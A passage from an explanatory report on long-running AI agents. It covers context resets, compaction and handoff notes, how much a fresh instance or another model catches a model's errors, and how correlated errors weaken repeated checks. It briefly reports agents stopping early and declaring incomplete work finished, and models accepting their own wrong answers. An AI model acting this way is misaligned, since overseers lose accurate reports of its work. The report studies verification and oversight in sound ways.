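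A cruder method is to ask the agent whether it has really finished. Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) recommends a loop that asks this each time the agent stops, up to a set limit, because the agent will often admit that the work falls short and continue. The guide pairs the loop with an outside standard, such as an existing program whose results the new one must match.

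Newer models need less of this structure. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic stopped dividing the work into one-feature stages and moved the separate tester to the end of the run. The tester was unnecessary for work the model could do reliably alone, but it still found problems in harder parts. *Memory tool*, Anthropic's current guide for developers, still advises testing a feature before marking it complete. Anthropic's software automatically adds a less cautious instruction for agents with this tool. Under it, Claude must look at its memory before doing anything else and record its progress as it works, but it isn't required to check what it finds there.

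The routine is better suited to claims that something works than to claims that something isn't the cause, because each feature on the list has a test and a note like "the cache is ruled out" doesn't. An operator could also list suspected causes and keep each one open until the agent has recorded the test that cleared it.

In the shop, even the start-up routine could mislead the next instance. Once started, the server would finally read the settings file, which switches the cache off. If the cache was causing the wrong prices, they would disappear even though nobody had changed the code. A less careful instance would mark the bug as fixed without asking why the prices had changed.

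## The case for keeping the history instead of restarting

On a third view, how much of the record the reader can see matters much more than whether the reader is a fresh instance or the one that wrote the notes. If a note says only "the cache is ruled out", either instance would need the log of commands to find out that the agent never restarted the server.

If that is right, a reset usually does more harm than good. It makes up for a weakness that some models had for a while, but it discards evidence that no later instance can recover unless the software has stored it.

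### Why Anthropic adopted resets and then dropped them

Anthropic built resets into its software for long programming tasks because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early and compaction didn't fix the problem. The resets worked, but Anthropic reports that they made the software more complicated, used extra tokens and slowed every run.

With the next model, Claude Opus 4.5, the habit had largely disappeared. Anthropic removed the resets and let one session run through a whole project, automatically compacting the context whenever it grew too long. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes the resets as "just overhead" on that model. Anthropic concluded more generally that each part of such software rests on an assumption about what the model can't do alone, which a new model can make out of date.

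This history supports only part of the third view. Anthropic introduced resets because the model stopped too early, and had no complaint about how the model read its own notes. Dropping the resets therefore doesn't show that a fresh reader is no more critical than the writer. Anthropic also kept its separate tester.

Anthropic's advice to developers is mixed. In 2025, its *Claude 4 best practices* suggested starting a new context instead of compacting the old one, because Sonnet 4.5 was very good at working out the state of a project from its files. *Prompting best practices*, the current general guide, extends this suggestion to the latest models and includes a start-up routine like the one Anthropic used for its web apps.

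The guides for particular recent models tend to favor longer sessions. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* says that the model occasionally suggests a new session or trims its own work when a session gets very long, most often because the software shows it a countdown of remaining tokens. It recommends hiding the countdown or telling the model that it has plenty of context left. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* advises developers to add to the conversation without editing earlier turns, and to try compacting later. Compacting early saves less than it used to, because re-reading already processed text costs 2.5% of the normal input price.

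But models still do worse as the context fills up, which is the reason for most of the advice in *Best practices*, Anthropic's guide to Claude Code. A long session eventually has to drop something, and the result then depends on the summary. Under the instruction for writing summaries in the Fable 5.1 guide, the model should keep exact numbers and any approach it set aside, along with the reason, but it may condense its own reasoning to the conclusion. In the online shop, a summary written this way would probably include the three wrong prices but might still reduce the test to "the cache is ruled out".

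Experienced users disagree too. slhck.info's *Agent handoffs and human bottleneck* (2026) prefers a written handoff and a clean context, because after compaction the user couldn't easily see what the summary had kept or which assumptions had survived. A handoff document lets a person question an assumption before the next session starts. calv.info's *The Oracle and the Firm* says a single long thread retains small details that matter later. These are individual impressions, and Anthropic's posts don't give figures comparing resets with compaction on the same tasks.

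### Eight lives or eight agents

The best evidence for the third view comes from a controlled experiment in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026). Liu built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In each "life", an agent reads a screen, types a few actions and sees what happens. The agent isn't told the goal. A life ends when the agent reaches the goal, runs out of moves or triggers a rule that stops everything. Each life is scored from 0 to 5, using five marks on the screen that show the agent's progress.

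One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show the settings the dials need. The first button starts a timed operation, and the second completes it, but only if the dials match and the agent has made one move in between. If the agent makes three moves without completing the operation correctly, everything stops. These rules don't appear on the screen, so the agent has to infer them from how the lamps respond and from what it did just before a life ended.

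Each life starts from a different layout, so the next player can't reuse a memorised route, but knowing a rule always helps. For every world, the designer wrote a note of at most 300 characters stating all the rules. A test model reached the goal in 95.8% of lives with that note and 0.6% without it. An adequate note of this length therefore exists for every world.

Liu compared two ways of playing eight lives. In the *memory* condition, one agent plays all eight in a single conversation and keeps the full history. In the *relay* condition, eight fresh agents play one life each. Each receives only a 300-character note from the previous agent, then writes a new note based on that one and its own life. Both conditions use the same layouts in the same order.

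The table gives average scores. For the relay and memory conditions, they cover lives five to eight, after the agents had time to learn. The last column is the gap between the memory and relay scores, divided by the memory agent's gain over an agent with no information.

| Model | No information | Relay | Memory | Designer's note | Share of learning lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% |
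| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% |

All six models learned less in the relay than as a single agent. For four of them, the eighth agent in the relay did about as well as the single agent did by its fourth life. For GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek, the eighth agent did only as well as the single agent after two and a half or three lives. GPT-6.1 Sol reached the goal in 57% of its late relay lives and 74% of its late memory lives.

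### Three possible causes of the loss

A relay differs from a single long run in three ways. A different agent plays each life, the agent sees 300 characters instead of the full history, and each note's writer has seen only the previous note and one life. Liu added two more conditions to separate the effects of these differences.

In the *record relay*, each fresh agent receives the complete record of the earlier lives, meaning every screen and every action. In the *compaction relay*, each fresh agent plays from a 300-character note, as in the ordinary relay, but it can read the record of all earlier lives when it writes the next note. If M, F, C and R are the average scores for memory, record relay, compaction relay and ordinary relay, the total loss splits exactly into three parts:

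M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

M − F is the loss from changing the agent. F − C is the loss from compressing the record once, and C − R is the loss from compressing it repeatedly, with each note based on the last.

On the ten worlds where GPT-6.1 Sol lost most, it scored 4.24 with memory, 4.29 in the record relay, 3.47 in the compaction relay and 1.65 in the ordinary relay. The total loss was 4.24 − 1.65, or 2.59 marks:

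- Changing the agent cost 4.24 − 4.29 = −0.05, which is effectively nothing.
- Compressing once cost 4.29 − 3.47 = 0.82.
- Compressing repeatedly cost 3.47 − 1.65 = 1.82, or 70% of the total.

For GPT-6 Astra, repeated compression accounted for 82% of the loss on its ten worst worlds. Fresh Astra agents given the full record also scored 0.49 marks higher than the agent that had lived through all the earlier lives, though the margin of error nearly includes zero. The weaker GPT-5.6 Terra gained less when the writer could read the record. Repeated compression accounted for 40% of its loss, and a single compression accounted for about as much.

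Choosing the worst worlds can exaggerate an effect, because some are chosen partly due to bad luck in the relay runs. But across all 56 worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol still recovered 0.39 of its 0.64 lost marks (about 61%) when the writer could read the record. GPT-6 Astra recovered 0.45 of 0.54 on the 29 worlds where Liu tested it.

These results support the claim that the surviving record matters more than the identity of the reader. But they are weaker evidence against restarts than the third view suggests. The compaction relay avoids most of the loss even though it also restarts the agent after every life and gives it only 300 characters. An operator can go on restarting agents if the software keeps the record and whoever writes the next note reads that record.

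An agent that never restarts can still lose its history through repeated summarizing, just as a relay does. Many systems keep a running summary and fold each new stretch of work into it, so every summary builds on the one before. Liu recommends storing the raw record outside the context and using it for each new summary, which takes up storage but no room in the working agent's context.

### What the notes left out

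Liu also checked the notes against the 323 facts of the 56 worlds, such as what ends a life or in what order to do things. A separate model read each note and answered a multiple-choice question about every fact, with "the note does not say" as one option. GPT-6.1 Sol's relay notes had 30% of the facts right after the first life and 50% by the fifth, and then stopped improving.

| What happened to a fact in the next note | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
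|---|---|---|
| Right, and still right | 89% | 87% |
| Missing, then added | 14% | 15% |
| Wrong, then corrected | 16% | 20% |
| Wrong, and repeated | 60% | 49% |

The agents were more likely to keep a true statement than a false one, so they weren't simply copying what they received. But they repeated a wrong statement two to four times as often as they corrected it, even though each agent had played a life of its own before writing. When they did neither, they presumably left the wrong statement out of the note in most cases.

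Missing facts were a much bigger problem in late notes than wrong statements, which made up only 6% and 4% of the facts. On the worlds that Liu graded in both conditions, GPT-6.1 Sol's late notes had 24% of the facts right in the ordinary relay and 47% when the writer could read the record. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 40% and 54%.

Liu's explanation is that notes contain conclusions, while a rule that takes several lives to work out starts as scattered observations. No single agent can interpret these observations, so none knows which ones to write down. In the online shop, an early session might see the server's start time in a command's output and have no reason to note it. The start time becomes important only when a later session changes the settings file, because the two times together show that the cache was still running.

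The pattern of losses fits this explanation. GPT-6.1 Sol lost 0.03 marks on worlds that the memory agent solved within two lives, 0.62 on those it solved in the third or fourth life, and 1.01 on those it solved later or not at all. The two strongest models lost most on worlds where an agent has to compare several configurations to find out what an indicator means. Weaker models couldn't learn many of those worlds even with memory, and lost more on worlds that the strong models found easy. Better models therefore still lose marks, but on harder problems.

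Better instructions to the writer barely helped. On its ten worst worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.65 when asked simply for a note and 1.98 when asked to revise the inherited note. Asking for a ledger of what the agent had confirmed, ruled out and left open lowered the score slightly, to 1.57. With twice the space, the score was 1.95 with the ledger and 2.48 with a plain note. Asking the writer to mark what it had verified and record what it couldn't explain didn't help either, even at 1,500 characters, where the score was 3.49, compared with 3.83 for a plain note.

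The plain note's score rose from 1.65 at 300 characters to 3.83 at 1,500, with no further gain at 3,000. The score probably rose because a longer note can include observations as well as conclusions. A 300-character note written from the full record did nearly as well, at 3.47.

The ledger's failure suggests that a list of open and closed suspects may not protect the shop's agent, because the writer can't record a clue it didn't recognise. Anthropic's list of features for its web apps was different because the first session wrote it before the work began and each item came with a test.

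Liu doesn't claim that losses this large would occur in real work. A note of 300 characters is about 50 words, far shorter than most progress files. The worlds also favour keeping everything, since eight lives of at most 60 moves make a short history compared with a week of debugging. And in the relay, each agent passed on only its note, whereas a programming agent also inherits the files.

### Taking over a half-finished repair

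In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) studied a case where the files do survive. They had one agent start on 75 repairs to open-source software and interrupted each repair at up to three points: after the first code change, the first test result and the first change following a failed test. At each of the resulting 181 points, they froze the files and had a second agent finish the job under four conditions: with the files alone, or with the files plus the full log, a free-form summary, or a structured note with fixed fields for matters such as changed files, test results and remaining doubts.

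The first agent was always Qwen3.6 27B, a small open-weight model. The table gives the share of repairs that passed the official tests, then the median number of events (actions and tool results) the second agent needed.

| Second agent | Files only | With full log | With summary | With structured note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 46.4%, 99 | 52.5%, 41 | 51.4%, 53 | 50.8%, 55 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42.5%, 49 | 49.2%, 21 | 44.2%, 33 | 43.6%, 39 |
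| Devstral Small 2 | 34.3%, 175 | 49.2%, 73 | 43.6%, 123 | 44.8%, 125 |

Both the full log and the notes saved effort. The log reduced the number of events by 57% to 59%, and the notes reduced it by 20% to 46%. The log made the opening prompt about twelve times as long (87,000 characters compared with 7,200), but the second agent still processed about half as much text over the whole job because it had less to rediscover.

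The gains in repairs solved were smaller and less consistent. The full log raised the success rate for all three models by more than chance would explain, but summaries and structured notes clearly did so only for Devstral. The overall success rates make the task look easier than it was, because at 61 of the 181 points the code was already correct and the second agent only had to avoid breaking it. At the 110 points with work left to finish, agents with only the files succeeded 14% to 24% of the time, and the best form of history raised this to between 24% and 28%. Gemma did slightly worse at these points with notes than with the files alone. KC and Budathoki warn that notes can do harm when they omit crucial evidence or when the reader trusts the earlier agent's interpretation too much.

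The history helped most after a failed test, when it raised success by up to 13 percentage points for Qwen and 19 for Devstral. The code shows what the first agent changed, but not what the agent tried, what failed or why it made the change. The same is true in the shop, where a new instance couldn't learn from the files that anyone had tested the cache.

The summaries in this experiment were written directly from the log, so the history was compressed only once. Qwen solved nearly as many repairs with the summaries as with the full log. This is consistent with Liu's finding that a single compression does much less harm than repeated compression, although KC and Budathoki tested only one handoff and none of the strongest models.

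A successor that doesn't know the history can repeat a step or miss one. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Restart*, give the example of an agent that has to pay an invoice and send the receipt. If a second model takes over after the payment and starts the task again, it pays the invoice twice. If it sees the payment and declares the job done, it never sends the receipt.

However, Deng and colleagues argue that the transcript alone isn't enough, because the successor can read all of it and still overlook the receipt. Across five sets of tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 58.9% when it simply took over from a cheaper model. It averaged 62.1% when the software first listed what was settled and what remained to be done, and 70.8% when the software also checked the successor's whole plan against that list before allowing any real action.

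### The old reasoning comes back with the record

Someone who favours fresh instances can reply that the full history keeps what a reset was meant to remove. Along with all the evidence, the agent keeps every mistaken argument and conclusions that may now be out of date. GPT-5 was more lenient toward its own patches when they were still in the conversation. In the calendar and mail experiments by Xu and colleagues, out-of-date experience did about twice as much damage in the conversation as in a memory file.

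The strength of this reply depends on what the record contains. Liu's record contained screens and actions but not the agents' reasoning. Fresh agents that read it did about as well as the agent that had kept its own words, and GPT-6 Astra's fresh agents did slightly better. In those worlds, the value of the history seems to have come from the observations. The full log in *Handoff Debt* included the first agent's messages, but the instructions presented it as historical evidence and told the second agent to check the files before relying on it. A direct test would give the same fresh reader the record with and without the old reasoning, and neither experiment did this.

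The agent doing the work can keep its history while a fresh instance checks that work. The guide that tells developers to reassure Claude Fable 5 about its remaining context also reports that separate checkers with a fresh context tend to do better than self-criticism. Anthropic offers a scheduled process called Dreaming, which revises an agent's memory between sessions by reading the stored logs. This is close to what Liu recommends, but Dreaming also reads the existing memory, so an old error could still influence the new version.

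In the shop, the software could give a fresh instance the commands and their results without the earlier agent's commentary. The instance would see a changed setting, a hundred page loads and three wrong prices, and would have to reach its own conclusion about the cache. But it would have the same weights as the agent that overlooked the missing restart, so it might overlook it too.

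## Whether a second reading by the same model is independent

If the first agent overlooked the missing restart because it was lenient toward a test it had just designed, a fresh instance without that context has a fair chance of noticing the problem. But every copy is prone to the same oversight if it came from the model's weights, and further readings then add little.

Shared context and shared weights can both make a second reading less independent of the first. An experimenter can tell how much each contributes by moving the reader to a new session, which changes the context, or by switching to another model, which changes the weights.

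### The same model in a new session

*Cross-Context Review* tested the same model in different sessions. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short works in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each received five deliberate errors, 150 in all. One error made a function for counting business days treat Saturday as a working day. The same model then looked for the errors under four conditions, with three runs of each.

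| Session | What the reviewer could see | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| New | The work alone | 28.6% |
| Old, one review | The whole conversation | 27.1% |
| New | The original request and the work | 23.8% |
| Old, second review | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.7% |

F1 combines two measures. Precision (P) is the share of reported problems that match a planted error, and recall (R) is the share of planted errors that the reviewer reports:

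F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If five errors are planted and a reviewer reports four problems, two of them planted, its precision is 2/4 and its recall is 2/5, which gives an F1 of 44%. The scores are low partly because reporting a real flaw that nobody planted counts as a false alarm. Even so, the reviewer that saw only the work missed almost three quarters of the planted errors.

A review in a new session reliably beat a second review in the old session (p = 0.004 after adjustment for multiple comparisons), but not a single review in the old session (p = 0.26). The paper's first version claimed that it reliably beat the single review too, but that claim was based on only the first run, in which the new-session review scored 37.2%. It scored 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two runs.

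The corrected version also excludes one of the three runs of single reviews in the old session. In that run, 92% of the reviewer's findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so nobody can confirm that they came from a real review. The run also scored unusually low, at 19.4%, compared with 25.7% and 28.6% for the other two. The new session's advantage over a single review is statistically significant only if this run is included. Nobody has verified the other runs against raw model output either.

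The model reviewed in English in the new sessions and in Korean in the old ones, and the scoring program compared its findings with Korean descriptions. This could have raised or lowered the new sessions' scores, which further complicates the comparison.

An operator who wants a second opinion should therefore ask for it in a new session. But these data don't show that a fresh reader finds more than the writer does on its first look.

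Reviews in new and old sessions also seem to find much the same errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) reused the reviews and measured how much pairs of them overlapped, counting the errors both reviews found as a share of those found by at least one. Two reviews in new sessions overlapped by 52.2% on average, while a review in a new session and one in the old session overlapped by 59.9%. If changing the session had altered what the model notices, the second figure should have been lower. The overlap fell when the second reviewer was a different model, to 46.1% with GPT-5.4 and 36.5% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Song treats these figures as descriptive, because reviewers that find different numbers of errors overlap less for that reason alone.

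### Planted errors and a model's own errors

Experimenters plant errors so that they know where the errors are and can score every review the same way. But planted errors make a fresh reader look better at finding mistakes than it is. According to Song's logs, separate sessions of Claude Opus 4.6 inserted the errors into the model's own finished work. The model therefore knew enough to write the correct version and then spoil it on purpose, and a fresh copy knows just as much. A natural error, such as the flawed test in the online shop, is different because the model thought it was right when it wrote it.

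Tsui tested three small models, with seven or eight billion weights, on natural errors, which were mistakes the models had made on maths and factual questions and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these mistakes as the user's, the models reached the right answer only 4.3% to 10.8% of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions. One of the three, Llama 3.1 8B, had recovered from 65.2% of planted errors in school word problems when those were presented as the user's.

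The natural errors came from harder problems on average, which explains some of the gap. But without the two most difficult collections, the three models still recovered from only 10.5% to 12.5% of their own maths errors. Tsui calls the result a lower bound on how many mistakes the models had enough knowledge to catch, since they may have failed to use that knowledge in other cases. That distinction matters less to an operator deciding whether to restart an agent, because the mistake goes uncorrected either way. The models were small and did not reason at length, so the percentages may not hold for current agents.

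Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, argues that a checker should be tested on errors from the model it will check. A checker can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones that model tends to make.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with fresh contexts. Six small open models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged wrong answers from all six. The judge saw the image, the question and the proposed answer, but not which model had written it. On average, models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers across the main tests. The comparison between answers from different models adjusted for some judges accepting almost anything and some models' errors being more convincing than others'.

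All six were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds of acceptance 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the judge had written the answer. A model that accepts 60% of another model's errors would accept 78% of its own at an odds ratio of 2.32, and 93% at a ratio of 8.53.

This is the best evidence that the weights themselves matter, because the judges had no earlier turn to be lenient about and weren't told who the author was. Hiding the proposed answer didn't solve the problem either. When a model answered the question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79.0% of cases.

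The result seems to contradict the earlier experiment by Khullar and colleagues, in which GPT-5 sorted its own patches almost perfectly in a new context. GPT-5 is far more capable than these six models, and the tasks also differ. A reader can often check a patch by tracing what the code does with the case in the bug report, which is easier than writing the patch. To check an answer about a scan, the model has to look for the same feature in the same image, so checking is nearly the same task as answering. The note about the cache is more like the scan, because checking it requires thinking of the step that the first agent missed.

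### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose a model gets some kind of judgement wrong with probability q. Let r be the correlation between the errors of two readings, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. The probability that both readings fail is

q² + r·q(1 − q)

The q² is what two independent readings would give. The rest is the covariance, the extra chance of failing together. Dividing the whole expression by q gives the probability that the second reading fails when the first one has:

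q + r(1 − q)

If q = 0.1 and r = 0.6, both readings fail together 6.4% of the time, compared with 1% if they were independent. The second reader misses 64% of the first one's errors, where an independent reader would miss 10%. The second reader is right 90% of the time in both cases, so testing its accuracy alone wouldn't reveal the difference.

A similar formula converts n correlated readings into an equivalent number of independent ones:

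n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten forks therefore count as 10/(1 + 9r) independent readings, or about 1.6 if r is 0.6. Adding more forks hardly helps, because the total cannot exceed 1/r, or about 1.7 here. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cautions that the formula is exact for averages of raw errors only when every reader's errors have the same variance. Forks of one model with identical instructions should come close to meeting this condition, but a panel of strong and weak models may not.

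### How strongly models' errors correlate

The value of 0.6 was only an illustration, but measured values for a single model are similar. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models decide whether an answer agreed with a reference answer or was otherwise correct. Each model judged every item ten times under each of three prompts. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between repeated judgements ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

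Repeated judgements from larger models were no more independent, though the largest model had only 32 billion weights and the researchers switched off extended reasoning where they could. The estimated maximum number of independent judgements that repeated judgements could be equivalent to ranged from 1.04 to 3.13, including results on a harder set of items.

Different models share many errors too. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels in online shops, used 21 judge configurations. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The study concludes that a new prompt adds much less than a new family. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. The right answer was the one most of 100 human readers had chosen.

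| Measurement | Readers | Error correlation | Equivalent independent readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Martinez | One model, ten times | 0.50 to 0.93 | 1.07 to 1.81 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 configurations from several families | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |

The two *SynthAVE* correlations give a rough estimate of how much changing the model family helps. If q is 0.1, a judge from the same family would miss 58% of the first judge's errors, a judge from another family would miss 41%, and an independent reader would miss 10%.

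Other studies found even closer agreement between different companies' models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers.

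Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If that trend has continued, switching to another frontier model gives less protection than it once did, although better models also make fewer errors.

### When five forks agree

Suppose the shop's software starts five copies from the same notes and all five leave the cache alone. With r at 0.6, their five readings would count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5 independent readings. Even that is too high, because the formula assumes that each copy made its own judgement about the cache, and a copy that moved on to another suspected cause without doing so adds no reading.

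Full agreement among copies that did make a judgement is weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those. Nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right on 99.99% of the items where they all agreed. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

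Han analyzed software that accepts a conclusion only if several checks all pass it. In one example, half of the conclusions are right to begin with, no check rejects a right one, and each check passes 30% of the wrong ones on average.

| Checks passed | Right, if the checks are independent | Right, if their errors correlate at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
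| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

Correlation between a model's checks reduces the value only of the checks after the first, because the errors that remain are ones the model has already missed. If the model can never catch some errors, repeated checking also can't raise accuracy above a certain limit. Suppose 50 of 100 conclusions are wrong, and the model can never catch 5 of those 50. Those 5 will pass any number of checks, so at most 50/55, or 91%, of the accepted conclusions will be right.

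Disagreement can be more useful than agreement. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Voting didn't help because the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

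The right answer was usually somewhere in the set, but voting couldn't identify it. In the shop, if one fork out of five suspects the cache, the software should test the server, which would settle the matter, instead of letting the other four outvote it.

### Preference for one's own style

A fresh instance might also favor old notes because they are written the way it would write them. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this by having five models answer questions about long texts. Each model then judged whether its own answer or a competitor's was better. The important cases were those where the model's own answer was wrong and the competitor's was right.

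Replacing two words in a model's own answer with synonyms made the model less likely to choose that answer. The same change had a much smaller effect when a model was judging two other models' answers, so the synonyms hadn't simply made the answer worse. This suggests that a model prefers its own answers partly because their wording is familiar.

Mahbub and Feng then had each judge paraphrase the competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected the preference to shrink further, but it grew. Once the styles matched, the judges chose the answer they agreed with. Rewording can't remove that part of the preference, because it depends on which answer the model judges correct.

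Much of the self-preference researchers have measured may have nothing to do with who wrote the answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chose the replacement about as often as its own answer, it was probably just unsure about a hard question. This uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half of the earlier results they reproduced were no longer statistically significant. Some preference remained, including in several larger models.

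Explicit labels may matter more than style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story requirements that models had picked from a common list, so there was no writing style to recognize. Without labels, the models did not favor their own selections. A selection's score rose when the researchers labeled it as the judge's own and fell when they labeled it as another's, whether or not the label was true.

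Khullar and colleagues found that naming an author barely changed ratings of insecure code, so the effect of naming one seems to vary with the task. The effect still weakens the assumption that a line such as "written by an earlier instance" is harmless.

"The cache is ruled out" is only five words long, so its style can hardly matter much. A belief shared by the writer and the reader about what counts as a sound test could matter more.

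### What another model or a test adds

Song also gave the 30 works to models from other companies to review. A first review by Claude in a new session missed 94 of the 150 planted errors. A second such review missed 86 of those 94 (91%), while a review by GPT-5.4 missed 65 (69%). The first Claude review and the GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of all the errors, compared with 42.7% for the two Claude reviews.

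The mixed pair may have done better because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer in this test, rather than because the two models differed. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors on its own, while Claude's other two reviews found 37 and 29. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found nearly as many errors as the mixed pair, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The first Claude review was also unusually good. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%.

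A weaker outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did not improve on Claude's F1 of 28.6%. It scored 24.0% when it saw the request and 27.0% when it saw only the work. The best choice of model also seemed to depend on the material. On code, Claude scored 40.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 37.2%, but on tutorials GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% and Claude only 24.5%.

Outside models also raise false alarms. Song estimated that 9.4% of these came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, mostly claims that a feature or tool mentioned in the work didn't exist. An agent that let such a reviewer correct its notes could replace a true line with a false one.

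A test can help even when the same model runs it, if the result would be different were the claim wrong. Jin and colleagues tried this on answers to questions about images that a model had already accepted. The model answered each question again without seeing the accepted answer. If the two answers differed, it wrote a neutral question about the feature in the image that would distinguish them. A fresh instance then recorded what it saw without knowing either answer, and a fixed rule determined which answer the observation supported.

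This caught 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers but also overturned 12.1% of the correct ones. With a fuller version, MirageCheck, models accepted wrong answers at a rate 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best method that had the model judge independently of the proposed answer. All the steps used the same weights, so the improvement came from how the model gathered and used the evidence.

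In the shop, the cache may have been off during the test, or it may still have been running. Loading another hundred pages wouldn't show which, because wrong prices could appear either way. A better test is to load a page, change that product's price in the database and load the page again. If the old price comes back while the cache is set to "off" in the settings file, either the cache is still running or something else is storing old answers. An instance that hasn't read the note could record the two prices.

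*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes how an agent that misunderstands a task can write a program and tests that agree with each other but are both wrong. Having another agent write the tests helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the same misunderstanding, for example by reading the first agent's code or explanations. A note such as "the cache is ruled out" could pass on a misunderstanding in the same way.

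### An experiment to separate the two causes

*Who Verifies the Builder?* leaves open whether a separate context is enough or whether the checker also has to be a different model. Song calls for an experiment that varies the writer, the reader and the context independently. For agents' notes, it could use two models of similar ability, A and B. Each would work on real tasks until it had made a good number of natural mistakes, and an outside test would establish which of its conclusions were wrong. The two causes predict different results for the mistakes that A made:

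| Reader of A's mistakes | If the context is to blame | If the weights are to blame |
|---|---|---|
| A, in its old context | Misses most | Misses most |
| A, in a fresh context | Catches many | Misses most |
| B, in a fresh context | Catches many | Catches many |

The experiment would then repeat all three readings with B's mistakes. If B is simply the better reader, it will do better on both sets. If shared weights are the problem, each model will do worse on its own mistakes than on the other model's.

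Earlier experiments cover parts of this design. Khullar and colleagues compared old and new contexts using natural errors, mostly with models reading their own work. Jin and colleagues compared a model's own errors with other models' errors, but only in fresh contexts. Song varied both the session and the reader, but used planted errors from a single writer.

In all of these experiments, the reader had to make a judgement. To cover ordinary handoffs as well, experimenters should tell half of the readers to review the notes and the other half only to carry on with the work.

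## Whether fresh instances check old notes or follow them

A restarted agent usually has a job to finish and reads its notes to save time. If it finds the note "the cache is ruled out", it may never look at the test behind that conclusion, even if it could tell that the test was bad.

How much effort it takes to check a note depends on where the evidence is. It may be in the context beside the note, in a log or on a server where the agent has to spend time or money to get it, or gone. Agents follow bad notes even when the evidence is already in the context.

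### When the evidence is in the context

In *The Delegation Danger Band*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) built tasks that an agent could always solve from the evidence alone. One example lists purchases of $40 and $30 on groceries, then $50, $25 and $40 on dining. The agent must name the category with the highest total. A stale note reads "Groceries is highest", which was true before the later dining entries, and a corrected note reads "Dining leads".

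Some copies of the agent received only the evidence. Others also received the corrected note, which Hu and Ramachandran call a curated handoff. A third group received both, plus up to 32 repetitions of the stale note, to imitate a full history in which an old conclusion keeps reappearing. The models were small, open Qwen3 models with extended reasoning switched off. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 25%.

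| Model size (weights) | Evidence only | With corrected note | With corrected note and 32 stale notes | With 32 stale notes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 53% | 82% | 53% | 22% |
| 1.7 billion | 66% | 97% | 47% | 1% |
| 4 billion | 82% | 100% | 97% | 10% |
| 8 billion | 85% | 100% | 98% | 6% |
| 14 billion | 80% | 100% | 100% | not tested |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 19 points lower with the full history than with no notes. The smallest model lost about as much from the stale notes as it gained from the corrected one, and the larger models were almost unaffected. The "danger band" in the title is the range of ability in which inherited notes do more harm than good.

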